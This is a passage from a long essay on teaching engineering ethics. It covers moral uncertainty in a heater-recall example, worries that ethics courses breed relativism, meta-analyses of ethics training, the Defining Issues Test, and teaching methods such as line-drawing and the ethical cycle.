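The calculation is still useful because it shows what the decision depends on. Colleagues who disagree about the recall can discuss whether $210 per owner is too high or too low, but they shouldn't treat the totals as measurements. In *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2019) argues that philosophers have been too simplistic in drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty.

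Extreme scores can also dominate the result. If the engineer multiplied deontology's scores by a million, 1 percent confidence in it would be enough to decide the case. Someone who is unsure which theory is correct may also be unsure whether to use this method at all. Brian Weatherson thinks any rule for handling that doubt would also be open to doubt, and that this regress defeats the project. Andrew Sepielli replies that taking account of some of one's doubts may still be better than taking account of none.

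### Finding another option

The engineer may be able to avoid most of these difficulties by finding a better option, as a magazine reader did for Jay. Suppose the heaters have electronic controllers. For $3 million, the company could warn every owner and send out software that limits the burner to settings where the valve rarely sticks. This would remove 90 percent of the risk, preventing 1.8 of the 2 expected deaths, or $23.4 million of harm. Subtracting the cost gives this option a consequentialist score of about +20, if owners don't much mind having less heat. Its deontological score might be −1, since the owners would know about the fault but the company would leave some of the danger in place.

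| Option | Weighted total | Total with deontology's scores tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | −4 | −12 |
| Recall | −8.4 | −8.4 |
| Warning and software limit | +11.6 | +10.8 |

The new option has the highest total in both columns, and the recall would overtake it only if the engineer multiplied deontology's scores by more than 51, so the engineer no longer needs a precise exchange rate. A strict deontologist could still insist on a recall, which scores 0 under deontology while the new option scores −1, but the disagreement would now be about the last tenth of the risk, which the owners know about.

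The new option also exposes a flaw in Lockhart's rule. Adding it increases the gap between the best and worst options on the consequentialist scale from 14 to 34, so the rule now multiplies deontology's scores by 3.4. The recall then beats silence, −8.4 to −13.6, although neither option has changed.

Engineers can't always find an option like this. If the heaters had no electronics, there would be nothing to update. The students in the refrigerator exercise couldn't invent a third refrigerant during the class. Looking for options also takes time, and people go on using the heaters meanwhile. The engineer who thinks of the software limit may not have the authority to spend $3 million on it. And some choices allow no compromise, such as whether the surgeon in Transplant kills the healthy man.

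Some solutions are worse than they look. The company could mention the fault on a web page that hardly anyone reads. The manager could then claim to have told the owners, even though few of them would know. *In Defence of Moral Pluralism and Compromise in Health Care Networks* warns that institutions that settle moral conflicts case by case may become less fair overall. For example, the heater company might offer free repairs to landlords who threaten to sue and only a software limit to everyone else. Each landlord might be satisfied, but families with the same heater would face different risks depending on whether their landlord had threatened to sue.

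### Whether it is incoherent to mix theories

The engineer's tables use two theories that can't both be true. The handbook authors who criticized students for adding rights to a utilitarian calculation would probably object to this. They also reject Bouville's suggestion that students look for a middle ground between considerations such as consequences and intentions. They think students may reach a compromise without realizing they have no coherent justification for it.

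The charge of contradiction is fair against a student who claims to be a utilitarian and then treats rights as an independent limit. But someone who is 60 percent confident in one theory and 40 percent confident in another doesn't believe both, any more than a forecaster who gives a 60 percent chance of rain believes that it will both rain and stay dry. Ross's view isn't contradictory either, because he thought that good results and promises both count and denied that either is the only thing that counts.

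*Ethical theories as multiple models* (2023) defends using several theories together in medicine, as partial, simplified descriptions of morality that complement each other. Engineers already work this way. They may treat a beam as a line with no thickness to find how far it will bend, and as a solid to find the stress around a bolt hole. A line can't have a bolt hole in it, so the two descriptions would contradict each other if anyone took both as complete. Similarly, a student can use consequentialism to check for overlooked harms and deontology to check whether anyone is being deceived, without asserting that either theory is complete. The AAPAE essay goes further, suggesting that ordinary people need the insights behind the theories more than the theories themselves.

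In *Whose models?*, Hardman and Hutchinson (2023) respond to this defense. They had argued earlier that medical and ethical thinking are different aspects of the same situation, which weakens the case for moral theory in bioethics. That objection is to relying on any theory, so it would apply equally to a clinician who used only one.

The handbook is still right that students should be able to explain why rights limit a calculation in one case but not in another. Calling the theories partial checks doesn't explain this, but students can look for an explanation by comparing cases, as in reflective equilibrium. An engineer who supports the recall because deceiving an owner is as bad as $300 of harm should use the same figure for the next fault, or explain what is different about it. If the figure falls to $50 when the engineer's own department has to pay, the engineer is picking and choosing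 among theories, as Saunders feared.

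## What ethics teaching does to students' beliefs, reasoning and behaviour

Ethics classes may teach engineers to switch between theories to suit themselves. The philosopher Annette Baier thought this was a likely result of courses that present several theories and show how their advice differs. *Anything Goes*, a post on a philosophy teacher's blog, quotes the main passage from her essay "Theory and Reflective Practices". Baier compares these courses to comparative religion courses, which she says usually leave students with no faith in any of the religions. She argues that ethics students similarly come to believe that "whatever they do in some difficult situation, some theory will condone it", while another will condemn it. Baier feared that teachers who tried to make their students more reflective might be destroying the consciences those students already had.

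The blogger doubts that even a badly taught course would make students give up morality for self-interest. But a course could turn students into relativists without making them behave worse, so its effects on their beliefs and on their behaviour need separate evidence.

### How a course can teach relativism

Callcut argues that the structure of introductory courses leads many students to conclude that nobody can justify any moral claim. The teacher presents a theory, explains the serious and perhaps fatal objections to it, and moves on to the next one. Students get good grades for understanding the objections and praise for inventing their own, and by the end they know what is wrong with every theory. Lawlor worries that they will then pick a theory arbitrarily, and von Kriegstein has seen students use theories to rationalize opinions they already had.

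The students' conclusion that nothing is really wrong doesn't follow from the objections. Transplant is a problem for act consequentialism only if killing the healthy man is wrong, so a student who draws that conclusion from it has rejected the judgment that the objection depends on. A teacher can point this out in a minute, but students busy memorizing objections for an exam may not notice it themselves.

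Many students are relativists before the course begins. The blog post *Anything Goes* mentions two common explanations, that they have fallen for a tempting but bad argument and that they are trying to express tolerance of other cultures. It accepts that both are partly true but puts more weight on a third, that students don't believe argument can make progress on moral questions. They have mostly seen people argue as politicians do, to win. A course in which people defend and contest every position will look to them like more arguing to win.

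One reader of the blog objected that students have respected arguments since childhood, when they wanted a reason for having to take a bath. The blogger replied that asking for such reasons shows little faith that reasoning can change someone's basic moral assumptions. If the blogger is right, students need to see an argument succeed. The blogger's favorite example is Thomson's violinist argument, because people on both sides of the abortion debate can learn from it. The comparison between the heater company and the used-car dealer could serve the same purpose in an engineering class.

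### Making relativism answer questions

Callcut would teach relativism as one more position with its own difficulties. If a course examines Aristotle, Kant and Mill but never relativism, relativists can challenge the other theories without having to defend their own. The teacher should first make the best case for relativism, because students who see a teacher sneer at it may suspect that it is the frightening truth. Callcut also warns teachers against asking too quickly whether we really don't know that torturing children is wrong. It is a good question, but students don't like to back down in front of their classmates and may defend a position they would otherwise have reconsidered.

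When Callcut asks students why they are reluctant to make moral judgments, their reasons often turn out to be moral. They know they can make mistakes, they dislike dogmatism, and the certainty of some people around them alarms them. A student who says that nobody should impose their values on others is relying on values such as tolerance and freedom. If the student replies that tolerance is only a personal preference, they lose the objection to dogmatism that made them a relativist, because they can no longer say that dogmatic people are doing anything wrong.

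Even this can backfire, because students who see relativism refuted along with everything else may still conclude that every view about morality has failed. Callcut therefore also teaches pluralism, including Wolf's idea that some moral questions have several reasonable answers, and reports that many students who begin the course calling themselves relativists leave it calling themselves pluralists. This is encouraging, but students also learn which words their teacher likes, so someone who still thinks that morality is all opinion could easily adopt the new label. Cole could check for this by asking students whether any answer about the port official would be a mistake, and why.

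*That Seems Wrong* recommends a different remedy, based on phenomenal conservatism, the theory that if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it until you find a good reason not to. A ball that looks red is probably red, unless you notice that it is under a red light. Punishing people for crimes they didn't commit also seems wrong, so the relativist has to give a reason to doubt that it is. The relativist can't dismiss everything that seems true, because an argument for relativism also depends on premises that seem true.

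This shifts the burden of proof to the relativist, who may be able to meet it. Nearly everyone who looks at the ball sees the same color, whereas people disagree about eating meat. The author answers partly that cultures can share values but express them differently because of their history or geography. That explains some disagreements, but probably not the one between Richard, who at sixteen thought that life comes from God, and someone who thinks a patient in pain should be free to die.

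The author recommends phenomenal conservatism as an effective teaching tool even if it is false, and doesn't claim that it is true. Effectiveness would be a poor reason to teach a moral belief, since by Hand's standard teachers should persuade students of a belief only when the reasons for it are good enough. The author partly avoids this problem by telling students that some philosophers reject the theory, and by trying only to get relativists to suspend judgment so that the class can go on discussing ethics.

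### Asking students whether they have changed

Baier and Callcut rely on their experience as teachers, but a survey by another teacher gives some reason to doubt that ethics courses generally make students more permissive. *Teaching applied ethics* (Harry 2019) describes a course on contemporary moral issues with 170 students. After the course, 34 percent said they had changed their minds about the morality of abortion, with slightly more moving towards the view that it is usually wrong than away from it. Sixty percent said they had changed their minds about whether sex between consenting adults is sometimes wrong, and most of them now thought that it sometimes is.

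The teacher had kept quiet about the answers, and on every issue at least 60 percent of students said they didn't know what the teacher believed, so these students were probably not just copying the teacher's views. But the survey had no comparison group, and students may exaggerate how much a course has changed them. Its questions were also about particular issues, so a student could have changed from "abortion is fine, in my opinion" to "abortion is wrong, in my opinion" while remaining a relativist.

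A teacher who wants to measure relativism directly could give students the same questionnaire before and after the course. The psychologist Donelson Forsyth published one in 1980 with ten statements about relativism, but agreeing with them doesn't always indicate relativism. One statement is that whether a lie is moral depends on the circumstances. Ross and any act consequentialist would agree, though neither is a relativist. A course that taught students about exceptions to moral rules could therefore raise their relativism scores by making them better at ethics. It would be more useful to ask students whether two people who give opposite answers about the same payment, in the same circumstances, can both be right.

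### How much courses improve reasoning

Researchers have measured reasoning much more often than relativism. They usually report an effect size, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. With an effect size of 0.4, the average student after a course scores higher than about 66 percent of students would have without it. A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes from many studies.

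Early results were disappointing. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, by Waples, Antes and colleagues, combined 25 evaluations of business ethics programs and found that the programs had minimal impact. In 2009, many of the same researchers pooled 26 evaluations of ethics programs for scientists and found a modest benefit. Separate seminars worked better than ethics lessons inside other courses, and programs worked better when students practiced on realistic cases. In 2017, Logan Watts and colleagues analyzed 66 studies of 106 courses, with 10,069 participants, and found larger effects.

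The larger effects don't necessarily mean that students reasoned much better. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, point out that Watts's team found an average effect of 0.78 on knowledge but only 0.39 on moral reasoning and 0.25 on moral judgment. Knowledge, such as what counts as a contribution to a scientific paper, is fairly easy to teach and to check with a multiple-choice test. Combining scores for knowledge and judgment can also make long courses look less effective. In Watts's data, courses of less than 8 hours had an average effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more, but this may only be because short courses tend to test knowledge.

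Katsarov and colleagues therefore kept the outcomes apart. They looked only at training in research integrity and found 30 usable studies, 13 of which had also been in Watts's analysis. From these they calculated 75 effect sizes:

| Outcome | Number of effect sizes | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 28 | 0.64 |
| Judgment about ethical problems | 23 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity, or noticing ethical problems | 13 | 0.42 |
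| Attitudes | 6 | 0.46 |
| Behavior, actual or planned | 5 | 0.69 |

The result for judgment falls to 0.33 after a correction for studies that were probably done but never published. The large result for behavior comes from only 121 people, and it measures what they said they would do and how confident they felt about doing it. Confidence is a doubtful sign of success. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* cites evidence that integrity training sometimes makes people overconfident about how ethical they are and how well they can handle ethical problems. The table could therefore record a student's overconfidence as an improvement in behavior.

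Reviews in other fields are mostly favorable. In *Bioethical knowledge in students and health professionals*, most of the 16 studies of bioethics training reported that it worked, although the courses varied a lot in length and format. *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know* revisits business ethics and finds that focused workshops for professionals do especially well. CathNews reports that a review led by Geetanjali Basarkod at Australian Catholic University, which it describes as the largest so far, found that dedicated ethics education improves moral reasoning from primary school to university. The early pessimism about ethics teaching therefore looks excessive, at least if the aim is to improve test scores.

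### Cases with feelings in them

In the integrity analysis, case discussions that ignored the psychological and emotional side of acting ethically had surprisingly little effect on students' judgment. Half of the teachers in a European survey of 99 considered case discussion the best way to teach research integrity. Katsarov and colleagues divided courses that used concrete problems into two groups. In deliberative courses, students discussed only what someone ought to do. In practical courses, they also dealt with their own feelings and motives, for example by playing a role or working through an interactive novel. Practical courses had an average effect of 0.63 on judgment, while the average effect of deliberative courses was 0.13, small enough to be due to chance.

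A deliberative class on Duchane's case would ask whether the engineer should warn the tenants. A practical class might have one student play Duchane while another, as the owners' attorney, reminds Duchane that the owners are paying. The student playing Duchane would have to put a refusal into words, and might notice how tempting it is to say that the faults need further study. By this standard, Cole's class on the port official is deliberative, and becomes practical only when Cole has a student stand at the counter with the invoice.

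These figures need some caution, since nobody assigned teachers to one kind of course at random, and teachers who arrange role play may be better teachers anyway. Katsarov and colleagues used regression to separate the effects of different course features, but they chose their best models after testing hundreds. The model for judgment explains 98 percent of the variation between studies with only 23 effect sizes, and a model can fit that well partly by matching chance patterns in the data. In that model, each extra teaching method makes a course less effective, but the simple averages don't fall steadily. They are 0.74 for courses with one to three methods, 0.07 for four to six and 0.60 for seven to nine. The advantage of practical courses is more believable because it also appeared for knowledge and remained when the researchers left out individual studies.

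The analysis also offers some evidence on whether to teach students a code. Applying ethical guidelines improved students' knowledge but did not clearly improve their judgment, and courses without guidelines tended to do best across all outcomes combined. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that people resist conclusions they didn't reach themselves, or put in less effort once they have been given the answer. They recommend that students apply guidelines to complicated cases that still require judgment. Only three studies measured judgment after a course with no guidelines, so these results are a poor reason to drop the code from an engineering course.

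Another analysis, which sorted 330 ethics training programs into eight types, gives a different impression. The average effect was 0.50 for programs that taught a professional decision process, 0.46 for those that taught the rules of a particular field, 0.37 for those that simply urged people to follow norms, and 0.31 for general discussion. So both method and doctrine had larger effects when they were about the students' own work than when they were general. This is encouraging for Reid as well as Cole, as long as Reid's lecture is about the bribes that engineers meet.

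### Courses with and without theories

These results don't settle whether to teach ethical theories, because Katsarov and colleagues did not record whether each course taught consequentialism or deontology. They recorded its length, teaching methods and use of guidelines. They called a course "theoretical" if students never worked on practical problems. Such a course might consist of lectures on authorship rules, with no mention of Kant, while a practical course might have students play a utilitarian manager.

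An earlier review they cite found that ineffective courses often put abstract moral principles ahead of clear guidance on handling ethical problems. This could lend some support to Lawlor and Davis. Harris could reply that he doesn't put theory first, since his textbook contains so little of it.

Studies of ethics teaching often don't report what teachers taught. In the Retraction Watch interview *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two researchers who had reviewed integrity training said that some studies gave the number and length of the sessions but not the curriculum or how it was taught. Nobody could repeat such a course even if it had worked. The researchers also said that some studies found text-matching software or practical exercises helped with plagiarism.

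A direct test would not be difficult. A large engineering course could randomly assign its discussion sections to two groups, with the same cases and the same number of hours. One group would spend two of those hours on utilitarianism and respect for persons, and the other would spend them on Davis's tests or von Kriegstein's vocabulary. Graders who didn't know which group a student was in would then mark essays on a new case, though they would need to agree on what good moral reasoning looks like. Katsarov and colleagues recommend trials of this kind, in which two groups take the same course with a single difference.

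### The Defining Issues Test

The best-known answer to that question is the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s from Kohlberg's stages. The original version has six stories, including Heinz's. For each story, a student says what the character should do, then rates the importance of twelve considerations. Those for Heinz's story include whether the community should uphold its laws, whether a loving husband would naturally steal for his wife, and what values should govern how people treat one another.

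The student then ranks the four most important considerations, which get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The main score, the P score, is the percentage of points that go to "principled" considerations, those that match stages 5 and 6. A student who ranks principled considerations second and fourth in every story gives them 4 of the 10 points each time, for a P score of 40, which is about average for a college student. Some of the twelve statements sound impressive but mean nothing, so that researchers can spot people who choose whatever sounds clever.

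The test favours some kinds of moral reasons over others, although the verdict on Heinz doesn't affect the P score. Suppose two engineers both refuse to approve a boiler that doesn't meet the safety code. One cites the right of the people nearby not to be exposed to danger. The other says that engineers should obey the code because the public relies on all of them to follow the same rules. Davis would consider the second argument a good one. But on a test like Rest's, it would probably count as conventional because it appeals to upholding rules, so the second engineer would score lower.

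Religious and political views can affect scores too. In a study from the late 1970s, fundamentalist seminary students scored low although they understood the principled statements, because they thought they should follow religious teaching instead of their own sense of fairness. Nicholas Emler and colleagues (1983) asked students to retake the test, answering as a left-wing radical would, and conservative and moderate students scored higher. Their moral reasoning could hardly have improved so quickly, so they must have already understood the higher-scoring answers and preferred others.

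Rest and his colleagues replied that people who understand both kinds of reasoning generally prefer principled reasons, that scores rise with education, and that the test predicts people's opinions on public issues even after allowing for their politics. These results show that the test measures something real, but not that high scorers reason better, since universities may also teach people to prefer the considerations their professors prefer. Switching to another test may not help much because, according to Katsarov and colleagues, all the measures of judgment in their analysis give better marks for appeals to principles such as justice and autonomy than for appeals to law or convention.

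The choice of test can also change which courses look effective. In 1985 Andre Schläfli, Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies that used the Defining Issues Test. Programs based on discussing dilemmas had an average effect of about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary academic courses. Deliberation therefore did well in these studies, although it did badly in the integrity analysis. One likely reason is that the test consists of dilemmas like those the students had discussed.

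In the integrity analysis, no study that used the Defining Issues Test found a significant gain on it, even when students improved a lot on other measures. One study didn't report its figures for the test because the effect was not significant, so the average of 0.41 for judgment is probably a little too high. The test may be too general to detect what students learn in a few weeks about authorship and data, or teachers' own tests may be too easy for students who have just taken the course. A student who had spent an hour on Davis's list would do well on an exam question that asked for possible objections to keeping quiet about a valve, but might still have no idea what to do about the nuclear waste.

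### Whether ethicists behave better

Baier's more alarming prediction, about conscience, has some experimental support. In experiments that Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak published in 2013, people who had just read an argument for relativism were more likely to cheat for a small reward than people who had read an argument for absolute moral standards. But the effect of reading a short passage may not last until the next day, and many experiments with similarly brief prompts have failed to replicate.

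Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that ethics professors behaved, overall, about the same as other professors in matters such as voting, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering emails from students. They surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments at universities in five American states, and checked some of the answers against other evidence. They found little sign that studying ethical theories either destroys people's consciences or makes them unusually good, even though ethicists have studied more of these theories than anyone.

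The clearest result was that ethicists were far more likely than professors in other departments to consider eating meat wrong, but only slightly less likely to eat it. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating beef or pork was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the other professors. The shares who had eaten the meat of a mammal at their last evening meal were 37, 33 and 45 percent respectively. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel had found that specialized ethics books were about 50 percent more likely to be missing from university libraries than comparable philosophy books, though students may have taken them.

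A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries also found that ethicists generally behaved no better than other academics. The exception was meat, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less. These findings don't prove that studying ethics has no effect on anyone. People who become ethicists may have been different to begin with, and older professors have had years to get used to ignoring ethical arguments. Schwitzgebel suspects that most people aim to be about as good as their peers. If so, colleagues may influence a new engineer's behaviour more than any course, whether or not it teaches theories.

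Research integrity training has similar problems. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* describes a short exercise meant to make scientists less willing to use such practices. It didn't work, and if anything it seemed to encourage them to rationalize. The article suggests that changing the institutions where scientists work may do more good than trying to reform scientists individually.

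### A class that changed what students bought

Schwitzgebel then ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer that had more encouraging results for ethics teachers. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Both groups read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity.

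The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on students' own accounts of their diets. Before the class, 52 percent of the larger purchases in both groups included meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 percent for students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent for the others. That is about the drop we would expect if the extra 14 percent who disapproved of factory farming had stopped buying meat completely, although it seems more likely that a larger number cut back a little. The researchers also gave students food vouchers, but few students used them and the researchers found no effect.

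In a follow-up, 730 students read and discussed the case for vegetarianism, and half of them also saw a film with footage of factory farms. The proportion who considered eating factory-farmed meat unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and the film had no detectable effect on this increase. Students again bought less meat afterwards, while purchases stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who had not taken part.

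*Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites both studies as evidence that teaching can improve moral behavior, and infers that teachers could probably instill open-mindedness or a love of truth in the same way. The inference is a stretch, because a student persuaded to be open-minded has no single, obvious change to make, unlike a student persuaded to eat less meat. Calling the change an improvement also assumes that the students were right to eat less meat. Someone who sees nothing wrong with eating animals would say that the class had made the students more anxious without making them morally better.

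The students read James Rachels's "The Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and could object to it in the discussion, so nobody indoctrinated them. But the course material was directive on a question that Hand says teachers should leave open, and more students accepted its conclusion afterwards. Schwitzgebel and his coauthors don't know which part of the lesson changed what students bought. It could have been the argument, the video, the discussion, or just spending an hour thinking about where meat comes from.

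The experiment is therefore better evidence for Reid's way of teaching than for Cole's. It suggests that students who hear good reasons for one conclusion sometimes act on it, which is what Reid hopes will happen with bribery. It does not show whether a class that gave equal time to both sides would have the same effect, and average purchases would be a poor way to find out. Suppose 20 students in a class of 100 give up meat after a balanced discussion, and 20 vegetarians in the same class decide that their reasons were bad and start eating it. The restaurant would sell about as much meat as before, although 40 students had changed their diets because of an argument. Opinions about abortion shifted similarly in Harry's survey, where a third of the class changed their minds but nearly as many moved one way as the other.

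Cole would need to measure whether students do what they have concluded they should do. A researcher could record each student's conclusion about eating meat at the end of the course and compare it with the student's receipts a few months later. The ethicists in the American survey did badly by that measure, since most of them disapproved of eating mammals and more than a third had eaten mammal meat at their most recent dinner.

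## What engineers should be taught

Engineering schools can't easily collect the evidence Cole would need, because their graduates face the hardest decisions years later and nobody reports the results back to the university. Accreditors instead ask what students can do by the time they graduate, which is easier to check.

### What programs must teach

In the United States, ABET accredits university degrees. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) lists seven abilities that every engineering graduate is expected to have. One is to recognize ethical and professional responsibilities and make informed judgments, taking into account how engineering solutions affect the economy, the environment and society. The document requires at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and basic science and 45 of engineering, but it sets no minimum for ethics and does not require an ethics course.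 The changes that ABET proposed in October 2025 for later reviews would not change the ethics requirement.

The Engineering Council's *Defining characteristics and Learning outcomes* (2020) requires British graduates to be able to "make reasoned ethical choices informed by professional codes of conduct". The wording is the same for bachelor's and master's degrees, although the Council expects more mathematics and science from master's students. A university can therefore meet the ethics requirement at bachelor's level and teach no more ethics after that.

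Neither standard mentions ethical theories, so Cole, Harris and Davis could each design a course that satisfies both. The American wording leans a little towards consequences, and the British towards codes. The phrase "ethical responsibilities" is broad enough to cover the heater owners' right to know about the valve, which a Kantian might complain isn't obviously an effect on society.

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* similarly call for computing students to make informed judgments based on legal and ethical principles. CSAB, one of the societies behind those criteria, reports that in July 2026 the computing commission proposed defining "professional responsibilities" and requiring programs to teach the responsible use of artificial intelligence. A final decision could come in fall 2027 at the earliest.

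### What programs do teach

In 2018 Justin Hess and Grant Fore reviewed published accounts of ethics teaching in American engineering programs and found that teachers mostly used professional codes, case studies and discussion. Martin, Conlon and Bowe describe similar teaching in a 2019 article, which Lawlor quotes in *Teaching engineering ethics* (2021). In the usual case study, one engineer faces a dilemma in a crisis, and students solve it with rules of thumb, a code or a theory. Martin and colleagues add that there is little or no evidence that case studies work better than other methods.

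More recent surveys mostly cover computing. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) cites a review of 250 programs in which 33 percent required a separate course on computing ethics. A survey of 100 American degrees, which also counted ethics lessons inside technical courses, found that 55 percent required some ethics teaching. In a survey of machine learning courses, only 12 percent had ethics content.

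### Teaching, preaching and training

ABET's earlier criteria required graduates to have "an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility". Some teachers wondered whether they now had to produce good people. Pfatteicher (2001), in *Teaching vs. Preaching*, argues that teachers should teach ethics rather than preach it, and that they can show students understand ethics without checking whether they behave ethically, before or after graduation, which teachers should not try to do.

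Reid's lessons about bribery meet this standard because they give reasons. A student who still thought bribery was harmless could get full marks by stating those reasons accurately and replying to them seriously. The current American wording requires judgments as well as understanding, but a student who writes an excellent judgment about a bribe can still pay one a few months later.

Abaté (2011), in *Should Engineering Ethics be Taught?*, argues that nobody can teach engineering ethics if that means training engineers to be moral individuals. But teachers can give students practice with cases, which uses the human ability to recognize patterns. Abaté compares this to teaching people to fish instead of giving them a fish. A student who has analyzed several conflicts of interest should be quicker to notice one on the job, and can then analyze it without having learned the answer in advance.

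Whether anyone can train engineers to be moral depends on how much "moral" includes. Schwitzgebel's students bought less meat after a single class, so teaching can change a specific behavior, at least for a while. Good character requires much more than that, and Abaté is probably right that an engineering course can't instill it.

The mechanical engineer Billy Koen (2003), in *On Teaching Engineering Ethics*, thinks that behavior is exactly what teachers should aim at. He relies on behaviorism, the psychological theory that people repeat what brings them rewards. A child learns the word "dog" by getting praise for applying it to dogs, tries it on a horse, and learns from the lack of praise to tell the two apart. Koen would teach engineers in the same way, with many pairs of similar cases, one ethical and one not. This has four requirements:

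- The cases in a set must all concern the same ethical distinction.
- The set must include unethical examples as well as ethical ones.
- The teacher must know which are which.
- Each case needs a date, because standards change.

To meet the third requirement, Koen would ask the largest possible group of credible engineers, ethicists, lawyers and members of the public what counts as best practice. He accepts that such a group may disagree and that its standard may be mistaken, as it was when credible doctors approved the Tuskegee study in 1969. The dates are a good precaution, since a set of cases from 1975 might have taught students that competing on price was unethical.

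Koen's stated goal, that students should be able to identify ethical behavior by the end of the course, is also more modest than the theory behind it. Abaté wants the same result from pattern recognition, but a student who identifies ethical behavior perfectly may still not act on it, for example by failing to report a faulty valve.

### Ethical problems as design problems

Engineering students already know how to deal with problems that have no single correct answer, because they design things. The philosopher Caroline Whitbeck, in *Teaching Ethics to Scientists and Engineers*, builds a teaching method on four similarities between design problems and ethical ones:

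1. An interesting problem rarely has a uniquely correct solution.
2. Some solutions are still unacceptable, and some are better than others.
3. Two good solutions may have different kinds of advantages, so that neither is clearly better.
4. A solution must achieve its purpose, meet the specifications and respect constraints that nobody has written down. It should also be reasonably safe if something goes wrong.

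In an ethical problem, the purpose might be to protect the public. The specifications might include meeting professional standards without neglecting other commitments, and the unwritten constraints include not violating anyone's human rights.

Whitbeck criticizes teachers who present ethics as a multiple-choice test. One such question is whether an engineer should report a safety problem to the media and lose her job, or say nothing and keep it. Students only have to judge the two answers, as a spectator would. Whitbeck would rather ask students what they would do if they suspected that cold weather was making the gaskets on their vehicle unsafe. They then have to find out how serious the problem is and devise a response.

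One of the practice scenarios is about a graduate student who made a small but notable improvement to Professor One's project and then moved to another project. A year later, the student hears that Professor One is publishing a paper with somebody else, which presumably includes the improvement. A class could work on it in four stages:

1. **Find out what is missing.** Students would want to know whether the paper really uses the improvement, and what earns authorship in this field.
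2. **Look for other interpretations.** Professor One may be taking credit for the student's work, but may also have forgotten about it or be planning to thank the student in the paper.
3. **Think of things to do.** The student could ask to see a draft, ask how the lab decides on authors, consult an ombudsman, or let it go. Students list ideas first and criticize them afterwards.
4. **Compare the options.** For each one, students consider Professor One's most likely reaction and the worst one.

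Asking how the lab decides on authors does well at the last stage, because it is fair to Professor One whichever interpretation is correct. Whitbeck also has students work out how they would phrase the question. Some MIT students interviewed possible supervisors about authorship before joining their labs, which is good practice and may prevent the problem.

Whitbeck's method doesn't require an ethical theory, but it does make moral assumptions. It treats human rights as a constraint that can't be traded off against other considerations. A deontologist would recommend this, but an act consequentialist would ask for a justification.

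The comparison with design also fails when no option meets every constraint. An engineer can ask a client to relax a specification, but Duchane can't ask the owners' attorney to relax the tenants' right to safety, because that right isn't the attorney's to give up. No test comparable to loading a beam until it breaks can show whether a solution respects someone's rights. The method is best at preventing the common mistake of weighing two bad options before looking for a third.

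### Drawing a line between clear cases

Sometimes an engineer knows the options but does not know how to classify one of them. Harris, Pritchard and Rabins's *Engineering Ethics* teaches a technique for this called line-drawing. Students describe one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly wrong, list the features that distinguish them, and decide which case the doubtful one resembles more on each feature.

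Suppose Cole's port official wants $60 in cash to inspect a shipment of pumps this week instead of next month. The paperwork is in order. The scores in the table below are invented. A feature scores 0 if it matches the acceptable fee and 10 if it matches the bribe.

| Feature | Acceptable fee | Clear bribe | The official's request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | The port authority | The official | The official | 10 |
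| Amount | $60 | $20,000 | $60 | 0 |
| What it buys | A faster inspection, open to anyone | Approval of unsafe pumps | An inspection that is due anyway | 5 |
| Openness | Published price and receipt | Secret | No receipt, but everyone at the port knows | 7 |
| Effect on others | Nobody loses a place unfairly | Users may get hurt | Other importers wait longer | 4 |

The average is 5.2, slightly closer to a bribe. But a student who counts the amount twice gets 4.3, and one who gives double weight to who gets the money and to openness gets 6.1. These differences show why Harris and his coauthors warn students not to treat line-drawing as simple counting. The technique helps students find which feature they disagree about, but they have to argue about its importance in some other way. Legislators disagree about it too. American law on foreign bribery exempts small payments that speed up routine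 official work, and British law does not.

Line-drawing uses almost no ethical theory and relies instead on clear cases that everyone accepts, much as Jonsen and Toulmin's commission did. But it only classifies cases. An engineer who concludes that the $60 is a bribe still has pumps sitting on the dock, and would do well to return to Whitbeck's third stage and look for another option, such as asking the official's superior for a written schedule of fees.

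### The ethical cycle

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleague Lambert Royakkers combine several of these techniques in what they call the ethical cycle. Their textbook, which was among those in Davis's page count, takes students through it. The case of the factory sensors that record workers' conversations can illustrate the steps:

1. **State the moral problem.** The statement should make clear what the problem is, who has to act, and why it is a moral problem. Here it might be whether the engineer should install sensors that record people without their knowledge.
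2. **Analyze it.** Students list the people affected and what they want, the values at stake, and the relevant facts, including unknown ones. They may not know, for example, whether the microphones can be turned off.
3. **List the options.** Installing the sensors and refusing to install them are only two of these. The engineer could also discuss the problem with the client and the workers, or suggest sensors without microphones. Reporting the client to an outside body is a last resort.
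4. **Judge the options.** Students first use their intuitions and ask which value seems most important. They then apply a code of conduct and the main ethical theories.
5. **Reflect.** Students compare these judgments, try to explain any conflicts between them, and choose an acceptable option. They can go back to any earlier step, which is why it is a cycle.

Theories come in only at the fourth step, when students already have options to test and opinions to compare with the results. Saunders recommends a similar order. This order also makes the theories easier to leave out, since a class could still complete the rest of the cycle with Davis's tests.

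The last step, "Reflect", is the hardest. It is a version of reflective equilibrium, so two careful students may reach different answers. A hurried student can also fill in all five boxes and simply repeat their original opinion in the last one. Teachers could discourage this by asking students to name one judgment they changed and explain why.

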